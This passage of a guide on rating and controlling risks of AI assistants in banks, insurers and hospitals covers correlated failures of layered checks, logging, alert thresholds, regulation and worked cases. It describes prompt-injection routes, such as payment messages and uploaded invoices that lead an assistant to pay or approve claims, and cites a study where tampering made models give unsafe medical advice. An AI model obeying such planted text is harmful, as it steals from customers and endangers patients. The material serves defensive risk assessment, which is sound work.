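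*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that helps estimate the risk of harmful outputs too rare to appear in ordinary tests. The method measures how likely each test query is to produce a harmful output, then uses the riskiest queries to forecast the risk across a much larger number of queries. The forecast still depends on the test queries resembling real ones.

The access control outside the model provides better evidence about the balance leak because it works the same way in all 18 million conversations. The bank's engineers can inspect its code and test every route to the account data.

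### When several layers fail together

The bank will probably use more than one defence against planted messages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual justification, which is that if defences fail independently, their miss rates multiply. Three defences that each miss 10% of planted messages would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the layers share a weakness, the same attacks may defeat all three, and together they miss 10%. Of 2,000 planted messages, 200 would then get through, compared with 2 if the layers failed independently. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, warns that layers that all judge a text's meaning tend to fail together. Its formula for cases between these two extremes gives 1%, or 20 messages, at the halfway point.

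For two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint rate:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two layers' misses. At zero, only the product remains.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this correlation for checks on AI agents' actions, using 560 actions that a check should block.

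| Two layers | Miss rate of each | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two models missed almost five times as many of the same actions as they would have if their misses were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The pair with fixed rules came close to the number expected from independent misses.

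This is a good reason to combine different kinds of control, but it doesn't show that every rule layer will complement a model well. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions outside the subject they usually cover. Yang also didn't test an attacker who adapted to the checks, and such an attacker could look for actions that get past both. There was too little data to establish that rules and models fail independently.

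Improving one layer may not improve the whole system. When Yang extended the rules, they caught more actions on their own, but no more of those that three language models together had missed. One model's miss rate also depended on how to count the 47 of 560 actions it sent for human review. It missed 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. A bank that counts such cases as caught needs staff who will read them and make the right decision.

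So the bank has to test the assembled assistant. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that estimates built from separately tested safeguards were too low in every comparison with enough data to judge. The estimate for wrongful refusals was also too low, at 60% compared with a measured 83%. For each test, the bank should record which layers missed the attack, because the totals alone don't show whether the layers share a weakness.

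### What to log

Even a thorough test can't cover what happens after it ends. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no test can rule out an attacker who does nothing until the system is approved. In a simulation, live monitoring that could withdraw permission cut violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks, but fewer tasks got done.

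This monitoring has no settled standard. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) reports repeated calls for more guidance. The report divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. If a bank's security team is responsible for all the monitoring, the bank may therefore overlook wrong answers and customers who trust the assistant too much.

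The logs have to contain enough to reconstruct what happened.

| Record | What investigators can find out |
|---|---|
| Session and customer number | Whose data the assistant used |
| Full prompt, with the version of each retrieved document | Whether the model followed a planted instruction or repeated an outdated page |
| Model version, on every call | Whether failures began with an update |
| Tool requests and the checkpoint's decisions | What the model attempted and what the software stopped |
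| Text of the confirmation screen and the customer's response | Whether the customer agreed to this payee and amount |
| Final reply | What the customer read |

Recording the model version with each call can reveal when the service uses a different version from the one the bank chose. When Yang requested a particular model, the service used a different version for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the substitution could be detected only from the version recorded with each call.

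These logs contain balances, payment histories and anything customers type, so a leak is a new threat scenario with its own rating. The bank should restrict access to the logs and delete them after a set period that is long enough to cover late complaints.

### Alert thresholds and new estimates

An alert threshold should be based on the prediction it tests. The bank predicted three thefts a year through planted messages, or 0.75 a quarter. If the prediction is right and thefts are independent, the chance of four or more in a quarter is 0.7%. If the real rate is 24 a year, the chance is 85%. Four thefts in a quarter is therefore a sensible point to switch off the payment tool and rate the scenario again.

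If two victims received the same message on the same day, the bank should not wait for a fourth theft before acting, because the match suggests that a fraudster has found wording that works and can reuse it. The bank should investigate every theft and let staff act before the count reaches the threshold. Earlier signs include failed tool calls and a sudden rise in blocked requests.

The bank can also update its estimate. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* combines an earlier estimate with the events and opportunities observed since. Suppose four thefts occur among 500 planted messages in the first quarter. The result depends on how much weight the earlier estimate gets:

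| Weight of the prediction | Calculation | Thefts a year |
|---|---|---|
| As good as 2,000 observed messages | (3 + 4) ÷ (2,000 + 500) = 0.28% | 5.6 (medium) |
| As good as 200 observed messages | (0.3 + 4) ÷ (200 + 500) = 0.61% | 12.3 (high) |

A prediction that rests on a guess about customers' attention should get less weight. The bank also has to search its logs for planted messages that the model ignored. Customers report thefts, but the bank may never notice these messages otherwise, and leaving them out of the count would make the failure rate look higher than it is.

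### Reviewers and the time to detection

Nobody reports a wrong answer that looks right, so staff have to read samples of conversations. For example, the assistant understates the card fee in 100 of its 50,000 conversations a day, which costs each of those customers £4. If reviewers read 50 random conversations a day, their chance of seeing the error on any one day is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰ = 9.5%. They would find it after about ten days on average, with a 5% chance of still having missed it after 30.

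Suppose 1,000 of those conversations are about using a card abroad, and one in ten contains the error. If reviewers read 50 from this group, they have a 99.5% chance of seeing the error on the first day. Using the assessment to choose which conversations to read makes the same amount of review much more effective. Some of the sample should still be drawn at random from all conversations, because the bank hasn't thought of every error.

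*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate. For an error that continues until someone corrects it, the number of queries depends on time:

Total loss = failures a day × loss per failure × days until correction

For the card fee, the first two terms come to £400 a day. The table includes one day for the correction, and the times for complaints and the audit are invented.

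| How the bank finds the error | Days until correction | Customers affected | Total loss | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily sample of answers about cards abroad | 2 | 200 | £800 | Low |
| Daily random sample | About 12 | 1,200 | £4,800 | Low |
| Customers' complaints | 30 | 3,000 | £12,000 | Medium |
| Yearly audit | 365 | 36,500 | £146,000 | High |

The loss becomes medium after 12.5 days and high after 250. Monitoring therefore changes the severity of this scenario, although it does not affect some of the scores used to choose controls. The bank should count the benefit only if it has measured its detection time. It can measure this by adding a harmless wrong answer to a sample and timing how long reviewers take to report it.

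### Shutdown and redress

When an alert goes off, someone has to be able to stop the harm. Each tool and data source should have its own off switch, so that the bank can turn off payments while the assistant continues to answer questions. If the only switch turns off the whole assistant, staff will hesitate to cut off 50,000 conversations a day over one suspicious payment.

The bank should decide in advance who may use the switch at night, and practise using it. If payments go through several systems, a switch that only hides the button in the chat window may leave the tool running. Some permanent fixes are faster than others. Gavish explains that Google can change its rules on confirmations, links and tool use through simple configuration updates, which are faster than retraining a model.

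Staff should save the relevant logs before changing anything, then search them for everyone affected. Customers then don't have to pursue refunds themselves, as Jake Moffatt did when he took Air Canada to a tribunal to recover about C$650. If the card-fee error lasts 12 days, the bank can find the 1,200 affected customers in its logs and refund each of them £4 without waiting for complaints. It should also send them the correct answer, since some may be about to travel.

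A refund helps much less after a privacy leak. If the former husband sees his former wife's payments, she needs to know quickly. The bank can offer her a new account number and help with safety, but it can't undo the disclosure. Good redress therefore doesn't justify accepting a higher likelihood for scenarios like this.

### When to rate again

An assistant can change the day after a review, so a review date isn't enough. Each of the following events should also trigger a new rating of the scenarios it affects.

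| Event | What may have changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Every failure rate measured on the old one | The model obeys a wording that it used to ignore |
| New tool | Severity, and the routes to harm | A tool that changes addresses lets a thief redirect a bank card |
| New data source | Who can plant an instruction | The assistant begins to read emails sent to the bank |
| Incident at the bank or elsewhere | Likelihood, and the list of scenarios | Another bank reports thefts through payment messages |
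| Change to a control | The residual rating of every scenario that relies on it | Staff raise a filter's threshold to reduce false alarms |

A newer model is not always safer in a particular job. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 3.8% of the actions it should have blocked and raised false alarms on 20% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 17% and raised false alarms on about 1%. A bank that upgraded its checker from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 would have had far fewer complaints but more than four times as many misses. If it monitored only complaints, it would have concluded that the control had improved.

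If every scenario lists its preconditions and controls, the bank's staff can identify the scenarios that a change affects and rerun only their tests instead of repeating the whole assessment. For a rented model, the contract should require notice of new versions and, where possible, let the bank stay on the old version until it has tested the new one.

### Who signs off

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, borrows a rule from safety-critical engineering. The developer documents everything it did to reduce a residual risk, and a "risk owner" then decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it. The owner therefore needs authority over the budget and the launch, so a security analyst who controls neither cannot fill the role.

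The bank might let a product manager accept low risks, but leave medium risks to the executive responsible for fraud losses and anything higher to a risk committee. The testers should give their results directly to the risk owner, because a product team with a launch date has a reason to describe 300 clean tests as proof of safety. For harm that falls mainly on customers, such as the balance leak, someone responsible for customers' interests should also have to agree to accept the risk.

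The approval should say what would end it. For the payment message, the record might read:

- Residual rating: medium, from a prediction of three thefts a year at £900 each.
- Evidence: 3,000 clean tests of the assembled assistant, in 300 different wordings, and a positive control that failed as expected.
- Main uncertainty: the 90% refusal rate, which nobody has measured on real customers.
- Stop condition: four thefts in a quarter, or two from the same wording in a day. The fraud team then switches off the payment tool.
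- Owner: the head of fraud, who accepts the risk for six months or until the model, the payment tool or its data sources change.

If the provider replaces the model after two months, this approval lapses, and the payment tool stays off until the head of fraud has seen new test results.

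## How banks and insurers apply the method, with a worked case

Financial firms answer to regulators for how they treat customers and run their computer systems, so a head of fraud who accepts a risk may have to defend that decision later. Few regulators supply a scoring method, so in most places the firm rates its own scenarios and chooses many of its own controls.

### What the rules require in December 2026

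The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems according to their use. An assistant that explains fees and makes payments is not high-risk under the Act. It would become high-risk if it assessed whether a customer could repay a loan, or if an insurer used it to assess risk or set prices for someone's life or health insurance.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires a process much like the assessment cycle. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluates them, adds measures and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act sets no scale for rating these risks, but it names areas of control, including data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties. For uses such as credit scoring, the date moved from 2 August 2026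 to 2 December 2027, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

Even with ordinary assistants, people must know that they are talking to an AI system unless this is obvious. The law firm Cobalt points out that the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS confirms that the postponement doesn't cover systems that interact directly with people. Providers must also mark generated text so that software can recognise it. AKOS gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems that were on the market before August. A bank that commissions an assistant and offers it under its own name is probably the provider, even if it rents the model. These duties apply whatever the assistant's risk rating.

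The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers all their computer systems, including AI assistants. A firm must set a tolerance for technology risk, review its risk scenarios at least once a year and, unless it is very small, reassess the risk after each major change. DORA names many controls, such as access limits, strong authentication, testing, backups and specific terms in suppliers' contracts, but each firm sets its own severity and likelihood levels.

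DORA does, however, list criteria for classifying incidents after they happen, including the number of customers affected, the duration, the data lost and the economic impact. A bank can use the same criteria in its severity table, so that its top levels roughly match the incidents it would have to report.

The main US guidance on model risk does not cover language-model assistants. Three federal agencies issued it in April 2026 to replace their 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers the model that calculates a credit score but not the assistant that explains the score to a customer. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the guidance will be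 most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. The consulting firm KPMG notes that they can still do so when weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or breaches of law. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the agencies' request for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI as planned. The OCC's November advice to examiners offers some guidance, namely that controls could be more intensive where the consequences of failure are greater.

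Singapore has gone further. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued final guidelines on 7 October for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Under the guidelines, boards and senior managers should set a clear risk appetite, and each firm should decide how to meet the expectations based on the nature and scale of its AI use. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability a year later.

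In its November 2025 draft, MAS did ask for a rating. *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes assessing each AI use by its impact, its complexity and the financial institution's reliance on it, both before and after controls. A bank would rely more on an assistant that sends replies directly to customers than on one that drafts the same replies for staff, because nobody checks the replies sent directly. Likelihood is not one of the three factors, but a bank that scores severity and likelihood could use complexity and reliance to justify its likelihood level.

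The draft named areas of control such as human oversight, testing and monitoring. MAS wanted controls to be proportionate to the assessed risk, according to its announcement in Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). Tan adds that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on whether AI agents need more guidance, which could affect any assistant that makes payments.

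The UK's Financial Conduct Authority announced in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies mainly on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, to communicate in a way those customers can understand and to monitor the results. Separate rules hold senior managers personally accountable. The Duty does not require firms to score risks or filter an assistant's answers. But a written threat scenario is evidence that the firm foresaw the harm, so a bank that lists wrong answers about fees as a scenario and does nothing about it would find it hard to defend itself.

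| Rules | Rating | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ordinary assistant | None | Disclosure that it is AI, and marking of generated text |
| AI Act, high-risk use (from December 2027) | Risk evaluation, on the firm's own scale | Names areas such as oversight and record-keeping |
| DORA | Technology risk assessment, on the firm's own scale | Names many |
| US model-risk guidance | None for generative AI | Left to the firm |
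| MAS guidelines | AI risk assessment; the draft used impact, complexity and reliance | Names areas, in proportion to risk |
| FCA's Consumer Duty | None | Left to the firm, which must avoid foreseeable harm |

A bank that operates in several of these places can keep one list of scenarios and note which rules apply to each. It shouldn't keep a separate severity scale for each regulator, because the same leak would then be rated high in one country's file and medium in another's.

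### The FINOS catalogue

The *AI Governance Framework* (2026) from the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS) lists AI risks for financial firms, groups them as operational, security or regulatory, and links them to mitigations. Its third version came out on 26 October. The framework also maps its contents to the AI Act and to material from NIST, OWASP and ISO. A firm first uses a short procedure to identify the risks relevant to its use, then looks up the mitigations for each one.

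The entries are more useful to a bank than general catalogues because their examples come from finance.

| FINOS entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | A customer asks for the last five transactions, and the chatbot invents a payment to an online shop that doesn't exist |
| Inadequate alignment | An answer about who can get a loan leaves out an exception in the bank's policy |
| Model versioning | The provider changes the model without telling the bank, and tested answers change |
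| Non-deterministic behaviour | Two customers ask the same billing question, and only one gets a clear answer |
| Availability | Very long prompts or a runaway script use up the budget, which FINOS calls "denial of wallet" |

The versioning entry links to a report about DPD, a delivery company whose chatbot swore at a customer after an update. FINOS recognises that keeping the same model version doesn't fully solve the problem, because answers still vary.

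FINOS also warns that retrieving the right documents reduces hallucination but can't guarantee that the answer matches them. Ordinary software can copy real transactions into the reply, but an assessor who relied only on this entry might accept invented ones as unavoidable.

As with other catalogues, the bank still has to rate each scenario itself, because a hallucination can be as minor as an invented €3 coffee purchase or as serious as an invented bankruptcy in a loan file. FINOS's members developed the framework, but their involvement isn't evidence that a bank using it has fewer incidents.

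Singapore has a more direct record of what firms do. MAS worked with 24 banks, insurers and other firms on an AI risk management toolkit, described in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). The toolkit's handbook includes case studies from participating institutions, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management Published*. Four days after the toolkit came out, the Association of Banks in Singapore published its own handbook on guardrails for generative AI.

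Firms need to check whether a control from a catalogue suits their product. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, suggests disclaimers and human review for false statements in messages to customers in its *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024). But staff can't review every reply in 100,000 conversations a month, and a disclaimer doesn't correct a wrong fee. FS-ISAC leaves each firm to judge its own risk tolerance and residual risk, since both depend on how the firm uses AI.

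### The case: a retail bank's assistant

The bank in this case operates in the euro area and is separate from the one in earlier examples. The bank and all its figures are invented. It plans an assistant that explains fees and customers' rights, reads a customer's accounts and makes payments of up to €5,000. The bank expects 100,000 conversations a month, with 40,000 questions about fees or rights.

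The assessment team uses a template that the bank already had for other products.

| Level | Severity of one event | Likelihood over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No customer notices | Rare |
| 2 | Annoyance, a short delay or a loss of up to €30 | Unlikely |
| 3 | A loss of over €30 and up to €1,000, or wrong information about a right | Possible |
| 4 | A loss of over €1,000 | Likely |
| 5 | Someone else sees a customer's financial data, or a customer comes to physical harm | Almost certain |

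The team multiplies the two levels. A score of 15 or more bars the launch, and a score from 8 to 14 needs a named executive's signature. The team accepts and records any risk that scores lower. Multiplied scores can put risks in the wrong order, so the team will check the ranking in euros afterwards.

Five scenarios remain after the team has merged duplicates. These are the scores before any controls:

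| Scenario | How it happens | Severity × likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of another customer's data | A customer talks the model into sending someone else's account number to a lookup that accepts any number | 5 × 3 | 15 |
| Payment caused by hidden instructions | The model obeys a message attached to an incoming payment and sends a fraudster money | 4 × 4 | 16 |
| Wrong information about a fee or right | The model uses an outdated page or misreads a current one, and the customer acts on the answer | 3 × 5 | 15 |
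| Offensive output | A customer provokes the assistant into an insult and posts it online | 2 × 5 | 10 |
| Overload | A script sends thousands of long messages, and other customers wait | 2 × 3 | 6 |

The team rates disclosure as possible rather than likely because the person needs both a reason to look and the other customer's account number. The fraud team expects two payment thefts a year, of €5,000 each. Offensive output is almost certain because some customers will try to cause it for fun, as happens with most public chatbots. Overload is only a nuisance because customers can still phone the bank or block a card in its app.

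The team has the best data on the scenario in which the assistant gives wrong information. Testers asked the assistant 2,000 realistic questions about fees and rights, and 30 of its answers were wrong. That error rate of 1.5% would mean 600 wrong answers a month at the expected volume.

Three of the five scenarios prevent the bank from launching the assistant. The bank could remove the payment tool and the account lookup, but the assistant would then do little more than the help pages, so the bank chooses controls instead.

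### Scores after controls

| Scenario | Controls | Severity × likelihood | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of another customer's data | The login determines which records the assistant can reach | 5 × 1 | 5 | Accept |
| Payment caused by hidden instructions | A low limit, and confirmation on a separate screen | 2 × 3 | 6 | Accept |
| Wrong information about a fee or right | Approved wording, and software that checks figures | 3 × 3 | 9 | Launch only with sign-off |
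| Offensive output | A content filter on replies | 2 × 4 | 8 | Launch only with sign-off |
| Overload | A limit on messages from each login | 2 × 2 | 4 | Accept |

The likelihood rating for disclosure falls to 1 only after engineers have tested every route from one customer's login to another's data. The bank also decides not to give the assistant memory between conversations.

The payment scenario scores below 8 only with both controls, the spending limit and the confirmation step. The assistant can now pay a total of at most €30 in any week, so a theft has severity 2. Customers who want to pay more use the app's ordinary payment screen. With the limit alone, the score would be 2 × 4 = 8. With confirmation alone, it would be 4 × 3 = 12. Either score would require a signature.

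EU payment law already requires strong authentication for most online payments, with an exemption for those of up to €30. The bank could have used that exemption to make the assistant more convenient, but it would have lost the second control. The team lowers likelihood by only one level for the confirmation screen because it hasn't measured how many customers would refuse a payment they didn't ask for.

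To guard against wrong information, compliance staff write fixed answers about customers' rights, and software compares each fee in a reply with the price list. Testers then ask 2,000 new questions and find three wrong answers, or 0.15%. The team considers errors at that rate "possible" and enters a likelihood score of 3.

The filter lowers the score for offensive output from 10 to 8, but an executive must sign for either score, so the filter doesn't change the decision. It could also block harmless replies. If the assistant writes 500,000 replies a month and the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, customers will miss 500 harmless replies. The executive could reasonably prefer a few more insults that customers deliberately provoked. The filter makes more sense if tests show that the assistant sometimes insults people without provocation.

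The bank's rule doesn't require the message limit either, but the limit costs almost nothing. A script that sends one message a second would send 86,400 in a day, which would cost €864 at one cent per message to process. A limit of 30 messages an hour cuts this to 720 messages and €7.20. Few real customers send 30 messages in an hour, although the limit would also affect someone who types in short bursts.

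### Checking the ranking in euros

Before controls, the payment scenario ranked first with a score of 16, and the wrong-information scenario scored 15. The team now compares what each would cost in a year. It estimates that a wrong answer costs a customer €40 on average, since many customers ignore the answer and a few lose hundreds of euros.

- Wrong information: 600 × 12 × €40 = €288,000
- Payments: 2 × €5,000 = €10,000

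Wrong information costs nearly 29 times as much as theft but has the lower score, mainly because of the likelihood scale. Two thefts a year count as "likely" (4), and 7,200 wrong answers a year count as "almost certain" (5), the top level. Wrong answers are 3,600 times as frequent as thefts, but their likelihood rating is only 25% higher. The higher severity rating for theft outweighs this 25% difference.

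Uncertainty in the estimates doesn't change this result. With 30 wrong answers in 2,000, the true error rate is probably between about 1% and 2.1%. If the average loss per wrong answer is €40, the yearly loss is roughly €200,000 to €410,000. That average would have to be below €1.40 for wrong answers to cost less than the thefts.

The number of thefts is less certain. A single wording that works reliably could push it past 58 a year, and thefts would then cost more than wrong answers. That possibility is a good reason to keep the payment limit, but not to treat the payment as the larger risk, because the bank's best estimate is two thefts a year.

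The order of the two problems matters little before launch, because the bank has to fix both anyway. It matters more after launch, when staff decide which conversations to read and what to improve next. With the controls in place, one theft a year would cost €30, while wrong answers would still cost 60 × 12 × €40 = €28,800, so most of the remaining work is on the fee answers.

The team leaves disclosure out of this comparison, because compensation is a poor measure of that harm.

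### What the bank should change

The residual score of 9 for wrong information is a mistake. The likelihood scale covers a year, and at 60 wrong answers a month, an error within the year is almost certain. When the team entered "possible", it was rating the chance of an error in a single question. On the original scale, the score is still 3 × 5 = 15, which bars the launch.

Correcting the score alone would not help much. The assistant would need an error rate under 1 in 480,000 to give fewer than one wrong answer a year, and the bank's own call centre would fail the same test. The bank should keep the score for rare scenarios and judge frequent ones by their yearly total.

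It might set a second limit based on expected yearly loss. A loss over €100,000 would bar the launch, and one from €10,000 to €100,000 would require a signature. For scenarios that happen more than once a month, the yearly loss would replace the score. For rarer ones, the stricter of the two results would apply, so the unprotected payment tool would still fail with its score of 16.

Under this rule, the risk of wrong information, estimated at €28,800 a year, needs the executive's signature. The executive should also see the range around that estimate. Three errors in 2,000 questions are consistent with a true error rate of 0.03% to 0.44%, or about €6,000 to €84,000 a year. The top of the range is below €100,000, so more testing before launch is optional. If the testers had asked only 500 questions and found one wrong answer, the top of the range would have been about €210,000, and the executive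 should have asked for more testing.

Some losses can also be far above the €40 average. If one wrong answer in a hundred costs a customer over €1,000, about seven customers a year would lose that much even with the controls. A customer could lose this much after being wrongly told that it is too late to dispute a card payment. The bank should list wrong answers about deadlines as a separate scenario with severity 4, and send those questions to staff until tests show that the fixed wording works.

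The sign-off rule should also require a named owner for every scenario with severity 5, whatever its likelihood. An insult that a customer provoked now needs an executive's signature, while the disclosure of financial data doesn't, because its severity of 5 and likelihood of 1 multiply to a score of 5. That low score depends entirely on one access check. If an engineer later adds a data source that bypasses the check, the score returns to 15, and no executive is responsible for noticing.

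The bank should also replace the words in its likelihood column with numbers. Level 4 could mean 1 to 12 times a year and level 5 more than 12, with lower levels for events that happen less than once a year. With this scale, the team could not have entered a 3 for something that happens 60 times a month.

| Scenario | Final decision | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of another customer's data | Launch, with the head of data protection as owner | A new data source, a change to the login check or any confirmed leak |
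| Payment caused by hidden instructions | Launch | A higher limit, or more than one theft in a quarter |
| Wrong information about a fee or right | Launch, with the head of retail banking's signature; staff answer questions about deadlines | More than 0.5% of sampled answers are wrong |
| Offensive output | Launch, with the head of customer service's signature; the filter is optional | An insult that nobody provoked |
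| Overload | Launch | An outage of the telephone line or of card blocking in the app |

The 0.5% threshold comes from the loss limit. At that rate, 480,000 questions a year would produce 2,400 wrong answers and cost €96,000. Reviewers need a large enough sample to detect when errors reach that rate. If they read 200 fee and rights answers a week, they should expect about one error a week at 0.5% and about one every three weeks at 0.15%. A single week would contain too few errors to estimate the rate reliably, so the bank should judge it over at least a quarter.

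The euro figures also help the bank decide whether to buy another control. A part-time reviewer at €15,000 a year would have to prevent just over half of the remaining €28,800 in losses to cover the cost. Updating the assistant's price list on the day fees change might prevent as much for less money, so the bank should try that first.

### What differs at an insurer

An insurer could use the same scenarios, but wrong information would usually be more severe. A bank customer loses €40 on a fee, while a policyholder who is wrongly told that a policy covers flood damage may find out only after a flood.

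Suppose an insurer's assistant answers 5,000 questions a month about what a policy covers, with the same 0.15% error rate. It gives 90 wrong answers a year. If one in ten of those answers leads to a refused claim, at a cost of €12,000 each, the yearly loss is 9 × €12,000 = €108,000. That is almost four times the bank's remaining loss, even though the insurer's assistant answers only an eighth as many questions. Under the bank's limit, the insurer could not launch the assistant.

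The error also takes longer to find than a wrong card fee, which appears on the next statement, because a wrong answer about cover may go unnoticed for years. Complaints are therefore a poor warning, and the insurer needs to keep records of these conversations for as long as customers can claim on the policy. It is safer for the assistant to quote the relevant clause and pass any question about a particular loss to staff.

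An insurer's assistant can encounter hidden instructions in the repair invoices and photographs that claimants upload. If the assistant can approve small claims, an instruction hidden in an invoice could make it approve the claim. Because the claimant may be the fraudster, approval has to come from staff or from fixed rules about the amount and type of claim.

The rules for banks and insurers also differ slightly. The US model-risk guidance is for banks, while state regulators oversee insurers. Many states have adopted a 2023 bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, under which insurers are expected to have a written AI programme with controls in proportion to the risk for consumers. In the EU, an insurer has to watch for changes in how it uses an assistant. Explaining a life policy is not a high-risk use, but using the same conversations to set a customer's premium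 is.

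## How health services apply the method

Clinical scales measure severity by harm to patients, so a plausible wrong answer can rank above a data leak. The bank's template gave the same severity rating to one customer seeing another's financial data and to a customer coming to physical harm, but a hospital has to separate the two. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a hospital's assistant whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee, and the assistant says yes. Taking the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. Showing the patient a stranger's appointment time would be a privacy breach but would probably injure no one.

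### Nagaraja and Bahsi's hospital assistant

In their healthcare case study from March 2026, Nagaraja and Bahsi rate threats to an assistant that gives medical guidance and can look up health records. They consider three goals an attacker might have: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and disrupting the service. They publish ratings only for the first. Both rating scales run from 1 to 5.

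| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare: needs an insider or unusual conditions | Negligible: no clinical harm |
| 2 | Unlikely: needs effort, stealth or a partly misconfigured system | Minor: affects a few non-critical patients, who recover easily |
| 3 | Possible: takes moderate effort or a misconfigured system | Moderate: recoverable harm to one patient |
| 4 | Likely: known techniques exist, against moderate defences | Major: serious harm to one patient or moderate harm to many |
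| 5 | Almost certain: trivial, or already seen in practice | Catastrophic: life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system |

The likelihood score for each route of attack depends on how much clinical knowledge and technical skill it requires. Prompt injection needs little of either and scores 4. Intercepting web traffic scores 3. Tampering with the model, or with the software that coordinates its tasks, scores 2 for most attackers and 3 for an insider. The easiest route in the attack tree sets the likelihood of the whole risk.

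| Risk | Route that sets the likelihood | Likelihood × impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | Prompt injection | 4 × 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | Prompt injection | 4 × 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | Prompt injection plus weak coordinating software | 3 × 4 | 12 |
| Mixing of patients' records | Poor separation between sessions | 3 × 3 | 9 |

Unauthorised procedures score only 3 for likelihood because they require both a misleading instruction and software that orders the scan or operation without a further check.

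Because the misdiagnosis score is based on the easiest route, making prompt injection much harder would lower it only from 20 to 15. An outsider could still intercept traffic or hijack a session, both of which score 3, so the hospital would have to deal with those routes too before the score fell further.

Some scores could reasonably be higher. Nagaraja and Bahsi mention that prompt injection is visible in real deployments, which fits their definition of level 5. At that level, the top two risks would score 25 and 20 and stay in the same order. They give mixing of records an impact of 3 because they count only clinical harm, such as a test that a doctor orders based on the wrong patient's history. The privacy breach belongs to the second goal, which they don't score, so their scores can't be used to rank a leak against a misdiagnosis.

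A larger limitation is that the assistant is only a design, and nobody attacked a working version. Two computer scientists assigned the scores. They planned to ask clinicians and security specialists to validate them but had not yet done so. The study also covers only attackers, so it would include the wrong ibuprofen answer only if somebody had caused it deliberately.

### How often manipulation works in tests

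*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), a study in JAMA Network Open, provides a partial check on the likelihood scores. The researchers simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They ran each of 12 clinical cases three times per model, with and without tampering. Five clinicians agreed on how harmful the target advice in each case would be.

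| | Unsafe advice with tampering | Unsafe advice without tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Three small models | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 4 of 108 (3.7%) |
| Three flagship models, one case | 14 of 15 (93.3%) | 0 of 15 |

The flagship models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded. In the small models, the unsafe advice persisted two turns later in 75 of the 108 conversations. The paper reports success in 33 of 36 extremely harmful cases and 42 of 45 highly harmful ones, but its list of cases implies that the two labels are swapped. Both rates are above 90%, so the mistake doesn't affect the conclusion.

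These results support a high score for ease once an attacker controls what the model reads, but they don't measure how often anyone tries. If attackers tampered with ten conversations a year, about nine would produce unsafe answers. A patient who manipulates their own conversation mainly endangers themselves. To harm someone else, an attacker needs a motive and access to that person's conversation or to a source the assistant reads. A likelihood of 4 is therefore probably too high for deliberate misdiagnosis of another patient, at least until the hospital has evidence of attempts.

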